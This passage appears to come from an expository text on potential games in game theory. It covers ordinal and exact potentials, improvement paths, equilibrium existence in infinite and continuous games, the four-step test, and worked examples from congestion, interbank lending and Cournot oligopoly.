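A generalised ordinal potential can miss equilibria because it may rise or fall when a deviation leaves the deviating player's payoff unchanged. Voorneveld (1996), in *Equilibria and Approximate Equilibria in Infinite Potential Games*, considers a game in which every payoff is zero. Every profile is an equilibrium and any function is a generalised ordinal potential, so the potential may have its only peak at one of many equilibria. With an exact or ordinal potential, every pure equilibrium is a profile from which no single player can raise $P$.

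A finite game has a generalised potential exactly when it has the finite improvement property, which means that every improvement path ends. Later writers loosened the requirement further with best-reply potentials and pseudo-potentials, which need only reflect players' best replies.

### When an ordinal potential exists

The trip round the last game is a weak improvement cycle, a closed sequence of unilateral deviations in which no deviator loses and at least one gains. A game with an ordinal potential cannot contain one, because the potential would never fall and would rise at least once, yet would have to end where it started. In *A Characterization of Ordinal Potential Games*, Voorneveld and Norde (1996) proved that a game has an ordinal potential if and only if it has no weak improvement cycle and its strategy space meets an order condition. This condition always holds when the strategies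 are countable, meaning that they can be listed as a first, a second and so on.

The potential is easy to build for a finite game without weak improvement cycles. Say that profile $y$ leads to profile $x$ if $y = x$ or if some sequence of unilateral deviations goes from $y$ to $x$ in which no deviation lowers the deviator's payoff. Let $P(x)$ be the number of profiles that lead to $x$.

Suppose a player gains by moving from $x$ to $z$. Every profile that leads to $x$ also leads to $z$. The profile $z$ leads to itself but not to $x$, since otherwise the gain would be part of a weak improvement cycle. So more profiles lead to $z$ than to $x$, and $P(z) > P(x)$. If the player is indifferent, $x$ and $z$ lead to each other, so the same profiles lead to both and $P$ does not change. In the prisoner's dilemma, the count is 4 at joint defection, 2 at each outcome where only one player defects, and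 1 at joint cooperation.

In an infinite game, the count can be infinite. If the profiles are countable, one can instead list them, give the first a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and let $P(x)$ be the total weight of the profiles that lead to $x$. This total is at most 1, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. The construction fails when there are uncountably many profiles, because uncountably many positive weights cannot have a finite sum.

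In some games every other construction fails too. Suppose player 2 chooses any real number $y$ and receives a payoff of $y$, while player 1 chooses 0 or 1. Choosing 0 always gives player 1 a payoff of 0, and choosing 1 gives a payoff of 1 if $y$ is rational (a fraction of whole numbers) and −1 if it is irrational. There is no weak improvement cycle, because player 2 loses by moving to a lower number, and while $y$ stays fixed player 1 cannot leave a choice and return to it without a loss.

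Suppose that the game nevertheless had an ordinal potential $P$. For each $y$, the values $P(0, y)$ and $P(1, y)$ would differ, leaving a gap between them. For any $z > y$, the players can get from player 1's better choice at $y$ to player 1's worse choice at $z$ through moves that each benefit the player who moves. Player 2 raises the number, stopping on the way if necessary at a rational or irrational number where player 1 gains by switching. The gap at $y$ would therefore lie entirely below the gap at $z$, so no two gaps would overlap. Each gap would contain a rational number, and these rationals would all be different. But there are uncountably many real numbers $y$ and only countably many rationals, so the game has no ordinal potential.

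The order condition excludes games like this one, where the deviations order the profiles without cycles but the order has too many separate steps to fit into the real numbers. Norde and Patrone (2001), in *A potential approach for ordinal games*, let a potential be a ranking of the profiles instead of a function with numerical values. A potential then exists whenever there are no weak improvement cycles, even with uncountably many strategies.

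### Potentials and mixed strategies

Allowing mixed strategies turns a finite game into an infinite one. Monderer and Shapley proved that if the finite game has an exact or weighted potential $P$, then the expected value of $P$ is a potential of the same kind for the infinite game.

If the other players' pure strategies are fixed, player $i$'s gain from moving between two pure strategies equals $w_i\,\Delta P$. If the others randomise, both sides of the equation are averaged with the same probabilities, so they remain equal. A move between two mixed strategies shifts probability from some pure strategies to others, so its effect is a weighted sum of the effects of pure-strategy moves, and the equation still holds. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both players choose by tossing fair coins, each expects a payoff of 4 and the expected potential is 2.5. If the row player switches to always defecting,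 that player's expected payoff and the expected potential both rise by 1, to 5 and 3.5. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) extends the result to games in which the players must respect shared constraints.

An ordinal potential need not carry over, and Monderer and Shapley cite a counterexample by Aner Sela. The same failure occurs in this game, where the column player has three strategies:

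| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 0; $P = 1$ | 0, 2; $P = 3$ | 0, 1; $P = 2$ |
| **B** | 0, 0; $P = 0$ | 1, 1; $P = 4$ | 1, 4; $P = 5$ |

$P$ is an ordinal potential because it rises whenever a player gains by switching strategies alone and falls whenever a player loses by doing so, and no switch leaves a player indifferent. Now let the column player also use the mixed strategy $m$, which chooses L or R with probability 1/2 each. Against $m$, the row player's expected payoff is 1.5 from T and 0.5 from B. The column player's expected payoff from $m$ is 0.5 if the row player chooses T and 2 if the row player chooses B.

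Suppose play starts at (T, $m$). The column player moves to M and gains 1.5. The row player then moves to B and gains 1, the column player returns to $m$ and gains 1, and the row player returns to T and gains 1. The player who moved gained at every step, and play is back at (T, $m$), so the game with mixed strategies does not have even a generalised ordinal potential.

This happens because an average depends on the sizes of gains as well as their signs. Against $m$, the row player prefers T because the gain of 3 against L outweighs the loss of 1 against R. The corresponding changes in the ordinal potential, 1 and −3, have the correct signs but make the loss larger than the gain.

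## Why a maximum of the potential is an equilibrium

All four kinds of potential support the same existence proof, and the proof needs only the weakest of them. It has two premises:

1. The function $P$ rises whenever a player gains by a unilateral deviation.
2. $P$ has a maximum, meaning a profile $s^*$ with $P(s^*) \ge P(s)$ for every profile $s$.

Suppose some player could gain by deviating from $s^*$. By the first premise, the deviation would raise $P$ above its value at $s^*$, which is impossible because $s^*$ maximizes $P$. So no player can gain by deviating, and $s^*$ is a pure equilibrium.

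The first premise, that $P$ rises whenever a deviator gains, is the definition of a generalised ordinal potential. The proof doesn't depend on the size of the gain or on how $P$ changes when a deviator loses or is indifferent. Rosenthal's $\Phi$ matches every change in cost exactly, which is more than the proof needs.

The second premise is also stronger than necessary. It is enough that no single player can raise $P$ by switching alone, even if several players could raise it together. The costlier equilibrium of Rosenthal's two-traveller network is an example. In Voorneveld's version, every player's payoff is replaced with $P$, and any pure equilibrium of the new game is a pure equilibrium of the old one.

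With a generalised ordinal potential, a player at an equilibrium may still be able to raise $P$ by switching to an equally good strategy. For example, in a one-player game with two equally good strategies, $P$ may be 0 at one and 1 at the other. Both strategies are equilibria, but only the second maximises $P$.

The players need not know about $P$ or try to increase it. Each compares only their own payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, they reach the maximum of $P$ only because each prefers to defect.

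### Improvement paths

In a finite game, one can prove that a pure equilibrium exists without looking for a maximum of $P$. Since $P$ rises at every step of an improvement path, the path cannot cycle and must end at a pure equilibrium.

Unlike the first proof, this one finds an equilibrium from every starting point. The equilibrium may depend on who moves first. In Rosenthal's network, if both players start on resource 1 and player 2 moves first, play stops at costs of 1 and 2. If player 1 moves first, it stops at costs of 1 and 1, where $\Phi$ is smallest.

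In a finite game with a generalised ordinal potential, every improvement path ends, which is called the finite improvement property. Monderer and Shapley also proved that every finite game with this property has a generalised ordinal potential.

For the converse, suppose that every improvement path in a finite game ends. No path can then visit a profile twice, because the players could repeat the loop for ever. A path therefore has fewer steps than the game has profiles, and among the paths from any profile $s$ there is a longest one. Milchtaich defines

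$$P(s) = -(\text{the number of steps in the longest improvement path from } s).$$

Suppose a player gains by moving from $s$ to $t$, and the longest path from $t$ has $m$ steps. Adding the move from $s$ to $t$ at the start of that path gives a path from $s$ with $m + 1$ steps. So $P(s) \le -(m + 1) < -m = P(t)$, and $P$ rises whenever a player gains by deviating.

In the game of T, B, L and R that introduced best replies, the longest path was (B, R) → (B, L) → (T, L) → (T, R). The values of $P$ are therefore:

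| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | −1 | 0 |
| **B** | −2 | −3 |

The row player can also go straight from (B, R) to (T, R), and that move raises $P$ by 3.

Milchtaich's function is zero at the pure equilibria and negative everywhere else, so its maxima are exactly the pure equilibria. Other potentials can have equilibria that are not maxima. For the four profiles of Rosenthal's network, $-\Phi$ takes the values −5, −3, −2 and −6, while Milchtaich's function takes the values −1, 0, 0 and −1, so the second profile is an equilibrium but does not maximize $-\Phi$.

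The equivalence also holds if players may deviate only to best replies. In a finite game, all paths of such moves end if and only if some function increases with every move. Having a pure equilibrium is a weaker condition than either. Matching pennies with the option Out has a pure equilibrium even though it has a cycle. Every weakly acyclic game also has one, because at least one improvement path from each profile reaches an equilibrium.

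### Games with infinitely many strategies

A potential always has a maximum when the set of profiles is finite, but may have none when the set is infinite. Suppose a single player picks a number $x$ from 0 up to but not including 1 and receives $x$. The payoff function is an exact potential with no maximum, and the game has no equilibrium because the player could always have picked a slightly larger number. The improvement path 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ... never ends, so an infinite game can have a potential without having the finite improvement property.

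The player in this example can still pick 0.99, which leaves less than 0.01 to gain. An $\varepsilon$-equilibrium is a profile from which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating alone. Every game with finitely many players, bounded payoffs and an exact potential has one for every $\varepsilon > 0$. If all payoffs lie between $-M$ and $M$, one deviation changes $P$ by at most $2M$. With $n$ players, at most $n$ deviations lead from any profile to any other, so the values of $P$ differ by at most $2nM$ and have a least upper bound. Some profile has $P$ within $\varepsilon$ of that bound. No player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating from it, because $P$ would rise by the same amount and exceed the bound.

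A potential game with unbounded payoffs may not have even an approximate equilibrium. In an example that Voorneveld takes from Norde and Tijs, two players each name a whole number, $i$ and $j$, and receive $i - j$ and $j - i$. The sum $i + j$ is an exact potential, but either player can always gain as much as they like by naming a larger number.

The proof also relies on the potential being exact, because it turns a small possible rise in $P$ into a small possible gain. An ordinal potential carries no such information. Change the payoffs in the number game to

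$$\frac{i - j}{1 + |i - j|} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{j - i}{1 + |i - j|}.$$

The payoffs always lie between −1 and 1, and each player still does better by naming a larger number, so $i + j$ is an ordinal potential. At any profile, at least one player has a payoff of 0 or less and can get as close to 1 as they like by naming a large enough number. The game therefore has no $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for any $\varepsilon$ below 1, although its payoffs are bounded.

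Both players in this game have infinitely many strategies. Voorneveld proved that if at most one player has infinitely many strategies and the game has a generalised ordinal potential, then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ and every number $k$ there is a profile where each player either can gain at most $\varepsilon$ by deviating or already receives at least $k$. The condition with $k$ covers games with unbounded payoffs, such as one where a lone player picks a whole number and receives that amount.

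Voorneveld constructs a sequence of moves that leads to such a profile, but there is a shorter proof. The other players have finitely many strategies, so they have finitely many combinations of strategies. For each combination, we choose one strategy for the remaining player that is within $\varepsilon$ of the best available or gives a payoff of at least $k$. If we restrict that player to the chosen strategies, the game is finite and $P$ is still a potential for it, so it has a pure equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the restricted player does at least as well as with the strategy chosen for the others' current combination, so their payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the best available in the full game or is at least $k$. The other players keep all their strategies, so they cannot gain by deviating in the full game.

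The same argument gives an exact equilibrium if the player with infinitely many strategies always has a best reply. Voorneveld ensures this by assuming that the player's strategy set is compact (for sets of numbers, closed and bounded) and that the payoff is upper semicontinuous in the player's own strategy. Upper semicontinuity allows jumps, but the payoff at a strategy must be at least as high as any limit of payoffs from strategies approaching it.

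### Continuous payoffs

If every player has a compact strategy set, every payoff is continuous in the whole profile and the potential $P$ is exact, then the game has an equilibrium, even if some or all players have infinitely many strategies. The players can move from a fixed profile $z$ to any profile $x$ by switching strategies one at a time. Since the potential is exact, $P(x) - P(z)$ is the sum of the switching players' payoff changes. Each of these changes depends continuously on $x$, so $P$ is continuous. It therefore has a maximum on the compact set of profiles, and that maximum is an equilibrium.

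With an ordinal potential, the changes in $P$ need not equal any payoff changes, and $P$ may fail to be continuous even if all the payoffs are. Peleg, Potters and Tijs had asked whether a game of this sort must at least have some continuous ordinal potential. Voorneveld answered with a game in which two players choose $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1. Their payoffs are

$$u_1 = \frac{x y^6}{(x^2 + y^2)^3}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{x^6 y}{(x^2 + y^2)^3},$$

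and both are 0 at $(0, 0)$. These payoffs are continuous. An ordinal potential is

$$P = \frac{xy}{(x^2 + y^2)^3}, \qquad P(0, 0) = 0,$$

because $u_1 = y^5 P$ and $u_2 = x^5 P$, and the multiplier in each case depends only on the other player's choice. When $x$ and $y$ both equal $t$, $P$ is $1/(8t^4)$, which grows without limit as $t$ shrinks towards 0. So $P$ has no maximum.

No other ordinal potential for this game has a maximum either. If the players start at $(1, 1)$ and take turns halving their numbers, they move to $(1/2, 1)$, then $(1/2, 1/2)$, then $(1/4, 1/2)$ and so on. Each player gains at each of their turns, so any ordinal potential increases at every step and has no maximum on this path. Voorneveld also shows that every profile off the path has a lower potential than some profile on it, so there is no maximum elsewhere.

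The game nevertheless has a pure equilibrium at $(0, 0)$. If one player chooses 0, both get 0 whatever the other does, so neither can gain by deviating. The payoffs and $P$ are all at their lowest there, but no single player can raise $P$, so the profile still satisfies Voorneveld's weaker version of the second premise.

That an equilibrium survives here is no accident. Kukushkin (2010), in *On continuous ordinal potential games*, proved that a game with compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs has a pure equilibrium whenever it has a generalised ordinal potential, whether or not the potential has a maximum. The proof brings the problem back to the finite case:

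- Suppose there is no equilibrium. Then at every profile some player gains by switching to a particular strategy.
- Because payoffs are continuous, the same player also gains by switching to that same strategy at all nearby profiles. Each profile therefore has a small region round it where one fixed switch is profitable.
- Because the set of profiles is compact, finitely many of these regions cover it.
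- Start anywhere and keep making the switch that belongs to the current region. The players only ever use their starting strategies and the finitely many strategies that the switches lead to, so they pass through finitely many profiles and must eventually return to one.

A potential rules out improvement cycles, in which a series of profitable deviations by single players leads back to the starting profile. The proof uses only the absence of such cycles, so the theorem also covers games whose profiles no numerical function can rank.

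Kukushkin also shows that from any starting profile, some finite improvement path ends arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, though it may not reach one. In Voorneveld's game, the staircase from $(1, 1)$ approaches $(0, 0)$, but a player with a positive payoff would lose by moving to 0.

Voorneveld's game does have a generalised ordinal potential with a maximum. One such potential equals $P/(1 + P)$ at every profile except $(0, 0)$, where it equals 1. Away from $(0, 0)$, it rises whenever $P$ does and stays below 1, so its maximum is at $(0, 0)$. Nobody gains by moving to or from $(0, 0)$, so a generalised ordinal potential can take any value there. An ordinal potential cannot, because it has to stay the same when an indifferent player moves.

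Kukushkin's theorem does not extend to best replies. Suppose two players each choose a point on a circle. Player 1 wants to be as close as possible to player 2's point, and player 2 wants to be as close as possible to the point a fixed angle ahead of player 1's. If the angle is an irrational multiple of a full turn, players who keep making best replies never return to the same pair of points, so there are no best-reply cycles. There is also no equilibrium, because player 2's point cannot be both the same as player 1's and that angle ahead of it. In a finite game, the absence of best-reply cycles would guarantee an equilibrium.

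### The work of finding a potential

The existence proof is trivial once $P$ is given, so most of the difficulty lies in finding $P$. The equivalence theorem does not remove this difficulty, because Milchtaich's function is defined only if there are no improvement cycles. Calculating it also means tracing the improvement paths, which already reveals the equilibria. A useful potential is a formula that covers a whole family of games and that a reader can check with a little algebra.

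The Bakers and Millers game shows how much such a formula can simplify the search for an equilibrium. Each baker and each miller chooses a location. A baker's payoff is the number of millers there divided by the number of bakers, and a miller's is the reverse, so everyone wants many trading partners and few competitors. If everyone can go everywhere, all of them sharing one location is an equilibrium, since anyone who left would have no partners. Finding an equilibrium is harder if each baker can reach only some locations.

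Krogmann, Lenzner and Skopalik (2025), in *The Bakers and Millers Game with Restricted Locations*, proved that this version has a pure equilibrium by giving an algorithm that finds one. The algorithm concentrates the bakers in as few locations as it can, then adds the millers one at a time wherever each does best. Finally it rearranges the bakers to maximise

$$\sum_{\ell} M(\ell)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{B(\ell)}\right),$$

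where $M(\ell)$ and $B(\ell)$ are the numbers of millers and bakers at location $\ell$. This is Rosenthal's construction applied to the bakers alone, who play a congestion game as long as the millers stay put. It is not a potential for the whole game. When a miller moves, the sum changes by an amount that depends on the bakers at the two locations and ignores the other millers. Much of the proof therefore goes into showing that the millers still have no reason to move after the bakers' rearrangement, and it relies on the millers being free to go anywhere.

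Alimi, de la Haye and colleagues (2026), in *An Entropy Potential for Type-Composition Games*, found a function that works for both groups at once. At a location with $b$ bakers and $m$ millers, count the ways to line them up if one can tell a baker from a miller but not one baker from another. There are

$$\frac{(b + m)!}{b!\,m!}$$

of them. The potential $\Phi$ is the sum of the logarithms of these counts over all locations.

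Suppose a baker leaves a location with $b$ bakers and $m$ millers for one that has $b'$ bakers and $m'$ millers before the move. The departure multiplies the count at the old location by $b/(b + m)$, and the arrival multiplies the count at the new one by $(b' + 1 + m')/(b' + 1)$. So

$$\Delta \Phi = \log\left(1 + \frac{m'}{b' + 1}\right) - \log\left(1 + \frac{m}{b}\right).$$

The two fractions are the baker's new and old payoffs, so $\Phi$ rises exactly when the baker gains. Bakers and millers enter the count in the same way, so the same calculation works for a miller. $\Phi$ is therefore an ordinal potential. It becomes an exact potential if we replace each payoff $u$ with $\log(1 + u)$, which ranks the outcomes the same way.

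In one of the paper's examples, location $v$ has 5 bakers and 7 millers and location $w$ has 3 of each. The counts for the two locations are 792 and 20, and their product is 15,840. A baker who moves from $w$ to $v$ raises their payoff from 1 to 7/6 and the product to 1,716 × 10 = 17,160. If a miller moves from $v$ to $w$ instead, their payoff rises from 5/7 to 3/4 and the product rises to 462 × 35 = 16,170. The product is largest, at 43,758, when all 18 players are in one location, which is the obvious equilibrium of the game without restrictions.

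The calculation does not depend on which locations are open to the player who moves, so the existence result holds when the millers are restricted as well, a case that the earlier algorithm could not handle.

Alimi and colleagues allow any number of types, and players may seek out their own type instead of avoiding it. *Strategic Resource Selection with Homophilic Agents* (Gadea Harder, Krogmann and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier model of choices such as which school to attend. A player's payoff is the share of users of the same type, up to a threshold $\tau$ beyond which a larger share brings no benefit. For players who consider how their own arrival changes the share, Gadea Harder and colleagues could prove the existence of an equilibrium only for $\tau$ up to 1/2.

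With the potential $-\Phi$, the existence proof works for every threshold $\tau$. When a player moves, $-\Phi$ changes by the logarithm of the new share minus the logarithm of the old one. A player can gain only if the share goes up, so $-\Phi$ rises whenever a player gains. Because of the threshold, $-\Phi$ can also rise when the player is indifferent. If $\tau$ is 0.6, for example, a player gains nothing by moving from a share of 0.7 to one of 0.9. So $-\Phi$ is only a generalised ordinal potential, which is all the existence proof requires.

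Alimi and colleagues describe $\Phi$ as inspired by entropy, a measure of how mixed a collection is, because the logarithm of the count is roughly the number of players at a location times the entropy of their types. They also disclose that they used ChatGPT to explore candidate potentials, including in the work that led to $\Phi$.

The function for a lending market is closer to Rosenthal's, but the strategy sets are infinite. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Interbank Lending Games*, model banks that lend to one another for short periods. The central bank sets a floor $r_{\min}$, which a bank can earn by depositing its money there, and a ceiling $r_{\max}$, which a bank pays to borrow there. Lender $i$ divides a budget $c_i$ among the borrowers in any amounts $s_{ij}$ and may keep some back. Borrower $j$ wants to borrow $d_j$ in total. The interest rate that $j$ pays falls in a straight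 line from $r_{\max}$ when nobody lends to $j$ to $r_{\min}$ when loans $X_j$ equal the demand. Writing $\rho = r_{\max} - r_{\min}$, lender $i$'s payoff is the interest earned above the floor:

$$u_i = \sum_j \rho\left(1 - \frac{X_j}{d_j}\right) s_{ij}.$$

To construct the potential, let the lenders arrive one at a time, and pay each of them the rate that would apply if nobody else came later. The sum of these payments is

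$$\Phi = \sum_j \rho\left[X_j - \frac{1}{2d_j}\left(\sum_i s_{ij}^2 + X_j^2\right)\right].$$

This formula does not depend on the order in which the lenders arrive, even though they lend different amounts. Loans of $s$ and $t$ from two lenders to the same borrower $j$ reduce the sum by $\rho s t / d_j$ whichever lender comes first. We can therefore treat any lender as the last to arrive, as in Rosenthal's games, so $\Phi$ is an exact potential.

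The second premise now needs its own proof, because each lender has infinitely many strategies. The budgets make the set of profiles closed and bounded, and $\Phi$ is continuous, so $\Phi$ has a maximum. $\Phi$ is also strictly concave, meaning that it lies strictly above the straight line between any two points of its graph, so it has only one maximum.

Tong and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium is also unique, arguing that every pure equilibrium of a potential game corresponds to a maximum of the potential. This is false in general for global maxima, as Rosenthal's network shows, but it is true in this game. $\Phi$ is smooth, and each lender's budget limits only that lender's own loans. For a small joint change in loans, the first-order effect on $\Phi$ is the sum of the effects of the lenders' separate changes. If no lender can raise $\Phi$ alone, none of these effects is positive.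 Because $\Phi$ is concave, it never rises above its tangents, so no joint change of any size can raise it either.

Suppose two banks have 50 million and 200 million to lend, and two borrowers want 100 million and 200 million. In equilibrium, the smaller bank lends its whole budget. The larger bank lends only 125 million, because lending more would lower the rate on all its loans by enough to cancel the extra interest. Both banks split their loans between the borrowers in the ratio 1 to 2, the same ratio as the borrowers' demands. With a floor of 2% and a ceiling of 3%, both borrowers pay about 2.42%. Tong and colleagues prove that equilibrium rates are equal across borrowers in every game of this kind, although each lender considers only its own interest and no one sets a common market rate.

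## How to test a game for an exact potential and compute it

Finding a potential for the bakers and millers took a clever guess, but exact potentials can be found without guessing. Monderer and Shapley proved that you can test whether a game has an exact potential by summing payoff changes, and that if it does, you can compute the potential with sums of the same kind.

### The four-step test

Choose two players, $i$ and $j$, and hold everyone else's strategies fixed. Player $i$ switches from $s_i$ to $t_i$, player $j$ switches from $s_j$ to $t_j$, then $i$ switches back, and then $j$ does. Add up the switching player's gain at each of the four steps, counting a loss as a negative gain. The game has an exact potential if and only if this sum is zero for every pair of players, every two strategies of each, and every combination of the others' strategies.

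One half of the proof is short. If $P$ is an exact potential, the deviating player's gain at each step equals the change in $P$, so the gains around a closed path sum to zero.

For the other half, suppose that every four-step sum is zero. Fix a starting profile $z$. To reach another profile $x$, let the players switch one at a time from their strategies in $z$ to their strategies in $x$, and add up their gains. If they move in the order $1, 2, \dots, n$, the total is

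$$P(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl[u_i(x_1, \dots, x_i, z_{i+1}, \dots, z_n) - u_i(x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, z_i, \dots, z_n)\bigr].$$

The total $P(x)$ does not depend on the order in which the players move. Swapping two consecutive players changes only the profile between their moves. Making the two moves in the old order and undoing them along the new route gives a closed four-step path, whose sum is zero, so both orders have the same total. Repeated swaps of this kind can turn any order into any other.

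Now let player $i$ deviate from $x$ to a profile $y$ that differs only in $i$'s strategy. Calculate $P(x)$ and $P(y)$ with $i$ moving last. Everyone else makes the same moves in both calculations, and their gains add up to the same amount $A$. Just before $i$ moves, play is at the profile $r$ in which $i$ still uses $z_i$ and the others have finished switching. So

$$P(x) = A + u_i(x) - u_i(r), \qquad P(y) = A + u_i(y) - u_i(r),$$

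and the difference is $u_i(y) - u_i(x)$, which is exactly the deviator's gain. Treating the deviator as the last to move is the same device that explained Rosenthal's $\Phi$. The proof does not use the number of strategies, so it also holds when players have infinitely many.

If a game passes the test, the deviating players' payoff changes add up to the same total along every path of unilateral deviations from $z$ to $x$.

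An exact potential is unique up to a constant. If $P$ and $Q$ are both exact potentials, a unilateral deviation changes each by the deviator's gain, so it leaves $P - Q$ unchanged. Players can get between any two profiles by switching one at a time, so $P - Q$ is constant. Choosing a different starting profile $z$ therefore only adds a constant to the computed potential, and all exact potentials of a game have their maxima at the same profiles.

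### Games that pass and fail

In matching pennies, the four switches round the table each gain 2, so the sum is 8 and the game has no exact potential.

Bach or Stravinsky passes. Suppose the row player prefers Bach (B) and the column player prefers Stravinsky (S):

| | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| **B** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **S** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Starting from (B, B), the row player loses 2 by moving to S, the column player gains 2 by moving to S, the row player loses 1 by returning to B, and the column player gains 1 by returning to B. These changes sum to zero, and a game with two players and two strategies each has only one square to check, so this game has an exact potential.

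We can build the potential by setting $P = 0$ at (S, B), where each person sits alone at the concert they like less. From there, the row player gains 2 by moving to B, so $P(B, B) = 2$. The column player gains 2 by moving to S, so $P(S, S) = 2$. From (B, B), the column player loses 1 by moving to S, so $P(B, S) = 1$. Both players get 0 at (S, B) and at (B, S), but $P$ is higher at (B, S) because either player would gain only 1 by joining the other there, compared with 2 at (S, B).

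A game can fail the test and still have a pure equilibrium. In the earlier best-reply example with strategies T, B, L and R, the mover's payoff changes by −2, −7, +1 and −1 along the cycle (T, L) → (B, L) → (B, R) → (T, R) → (T, L), which adds up to −9 rather than 0. Rescaling the payoffs does not help, because the row player's changes add up to −1 and the column player's to −8, and two negative numbers cannot cancel under any positive weights. The game has only an ordinal potential.

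Another way to write the test shows what it requires of the players. Let

$$D_i = \bigl[u_i(t_i, t_j) - u_i(s_i, t_j)\bigr] - \bigl[u_i(t_i, s_j) - u_i(s_i, s_j)\bigr],$$

with the other players' strategies left out of the notation. This is the amount by which $j$'s switch raises what $i$ gains by switching. Rearranging the four gains shows that their sum is $D_j - D_i$, so an exact potential exists if and only if $D_i = D_j$ in every case. Each player's switch must affect the other's incentive to switch by the same amount.

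In Bach or Stravinsky, the row player loses 2 by switching from B to S if the column player plays B, and gains 1 if the column player plays S, so $D_1 = 3$. The column player's corresponding gains are −1 and 2, so $D_2 = 3$ as well. In matching pennies, $D_1 = 4$ and $D_2 = -4$, because the row player wants the coins to match and the column player wants them to differ.

### Smooth payoffs

Now suppose that each player chooses a number from an interval and that payoffs are twice continuously differentiable. Dividing $D_i$ by the sizes of the two switches and letting both shrink to zero gives the cross-derivative of $i$'s payoff. An exact potential therefore requires

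$$\frac{\partial^2 u_i}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j} = \frac{\partial^2 u_j}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

at every profile and for every pair of players. The condition is also sufficient, because $D_i$ for any two switches is the integral of $i$'s cross-derivative over the rectangle between them. If the cross-derivatives agree everywhere, so do the integrals, and the game passes the four-step test. This is the equation for weighted potentials with every weight equal to 1.

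In a Cournot duopoly, two firms choose their outputs $q_1$ and $q_2$ at the same time. If the price is $12 - Q$, where $Q = q_1 + q_2$, and production costs nothing, firm 1's profit is $q_1(12 - q_1 - q_2)$ and firm 2's is $q_2(12 - q_1 - q_2)$. The two profits have the same cross-derivative, $-1$, so the game has an exact potential. With a price of $a - bQ$, the cross-derivative would be $-b$, which Monderer and Shapley's 1996 text misprints as $a$.

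The potential comes from adding gains along a path from $(0, 0)$. Firm 1 moves first and gains $q_1(12 - q_1)$. Firm 2 then gains $q_2(12 - q_1 - q_2)$. The sum is

$$P = 12(q_1 + q_2) - q_1^2 - q_2^2 - q_1 q_2.$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives $12 - 2q_1 - q_2 = 0$ and $12 - 2q_2 - q_1 = 0$, so each firm produces 4. The potential is strictly concave, so this point is its only maximum and the game's equilibrium. The price is 4 and each firm earns 16.

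The firms could earn more together. Their joint profit, $Q(12 - Q)$, is largest at a total output of 6, and they would earn 18 each if they split that output equally. But one firm could then raise its output from 3 to 4.5 and earn 20.25. Its gain of 2.25 equals the increase in $P$, from 45 to 47.25.

The result depends on the price formula holding even when total output exceeds 12 and the price is negative. Suppose instead that the price stops at zero, and that firm 1 moves from 0 to 9, firm 2 moves from 0 to 6, firm 1 returns to 0, and firm 2 returns to 0. Firm 1 gains 27 from its first move. The next two moves don't change the moving firm's profit, because the price is zero when the firms produce 9 and 6. Firm 2 then loses 36 by returning to 0. The changes sum to −9 rather than 0, so the game no longer has an exact potential, though producing 4 each is still an equilibrium.

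### What an oligopoly maximises

A monopolist maximises profit, and an industry of price-taking firms behaves as if it were maximising social welfare. Slade (1994), in *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, asked whether a market with a few strategic firms also behaves as if it were maximising something. She derived conditions under which the equilibria of such a game look, to an outside observer, like solutions of a single optimisation problem, and called its objective function "fictitious". She also showed that equilibria that do not maximise this function are generically unstable.

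Monderer and Shapley raised the same question about their own Cournot potential and said they had no answer. For the duopoly above, it helps to compare the potential with two familiar quantities. Total surplus here is the firms' profits plus the difference between what the goods are worth to consumers and what consumers pay for them.

| | Formula | Largest at total output |
|---|---|---|
| Joint profit | $12Q - q_1^2 - q_2^2 - 2q_1q_2$ | 6 |
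| Potential | $12Q - q_1^2 - q_2^2 - q_1q_2$ | 8 |
| Total surplus | $12Q - \tfrac12 q_1^2 - \tfrac12 q_2^2 - q_1q_2$ | 12 |

The potential has the same squared terms as joint profit and the same cross term as total surplus. This matches a firm's incentives when it produces a little more. The firm counts the revenue it loses from the lower price on its own units, a loss that cancels out in total surplus because consumers gain the same amount. It ignores the revenue its rival loses from the lower price, which joint profit includes.

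The potential also equals total surplus minus $\tfrac12(q_1^2 + q_2^2)$, so it is what total surplus would be if producing $q_i$ cost $\tfrac12 q_i^2$. A planner maximising surplus in that hypothetical industry would choose the duopoly's equilibrium outputs, and so would price-taking firms with those costs. Someone who saw only prices and outputs could not tell the price-taking industry from the duopoly with no costs. The "fictitious" function therefore measures surplus in a hypothetical industry, and neither firm in the actual duopoly wants to maximise it.

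The same mixture appears with many firms and different products. *Product Differentiation and Oligopoly* (Pellegrino, 2025) models US public firms as a network of rivals whose products overlap to varying degrees. In a linear version of such a market, firm $i$'s price falls by $\sigma_{ij}$ for each unit that firm $j$ sells. Because $\sigma_{ij}$ depends on how similar the two products are, $\sigma_{ij} = \sigma_{ji}$. The cross-derivatives of the two firms' profits, $-\sigma_{ij}$ and $-\sigma_{ji}$, are therefore equal, and the game passes the test whatever the firms' costs. Its potential subtracts $\sigma_{ij} q_i q_j$ once for each pair of rivals, as total surplus does, while joint profit subtracts it twice.

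### Why ordinal potentials are harder

No known counterpart of the cross-derivative test fully settles whether a game has an ordinal potential. Ewerhart's condition covers only interior equilibria. It implies that if a game has any of the four kinds of potential, two players' cross-derivatives cannot have opposite signs at an interior equilibrium. A positive cross-derivative means that a player wants to choose higher when the other does, and a negative one means that the player wants to choose lower.

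An example shows why. Let $u_1 = -x_1^2 + x_1x_2$ and $u_2 = -x_2^2 - x_1x_2$. The only equilibrium is $(0, 0)$, and the cross-derivatives there are 1 and −1. Now send the players round a square centred on the equilibrium:

$$(-1, 1) \to (1, 1) \to (1, -1) \to (-1, -1) \to (-1, 1).$$

At each step the deviator's payoff rises from −2 to 0. The players can cycle forever, as in matching pennies, so the game has no potential of any kind, even though it has a pure equilibrium in the middle of the cycle.

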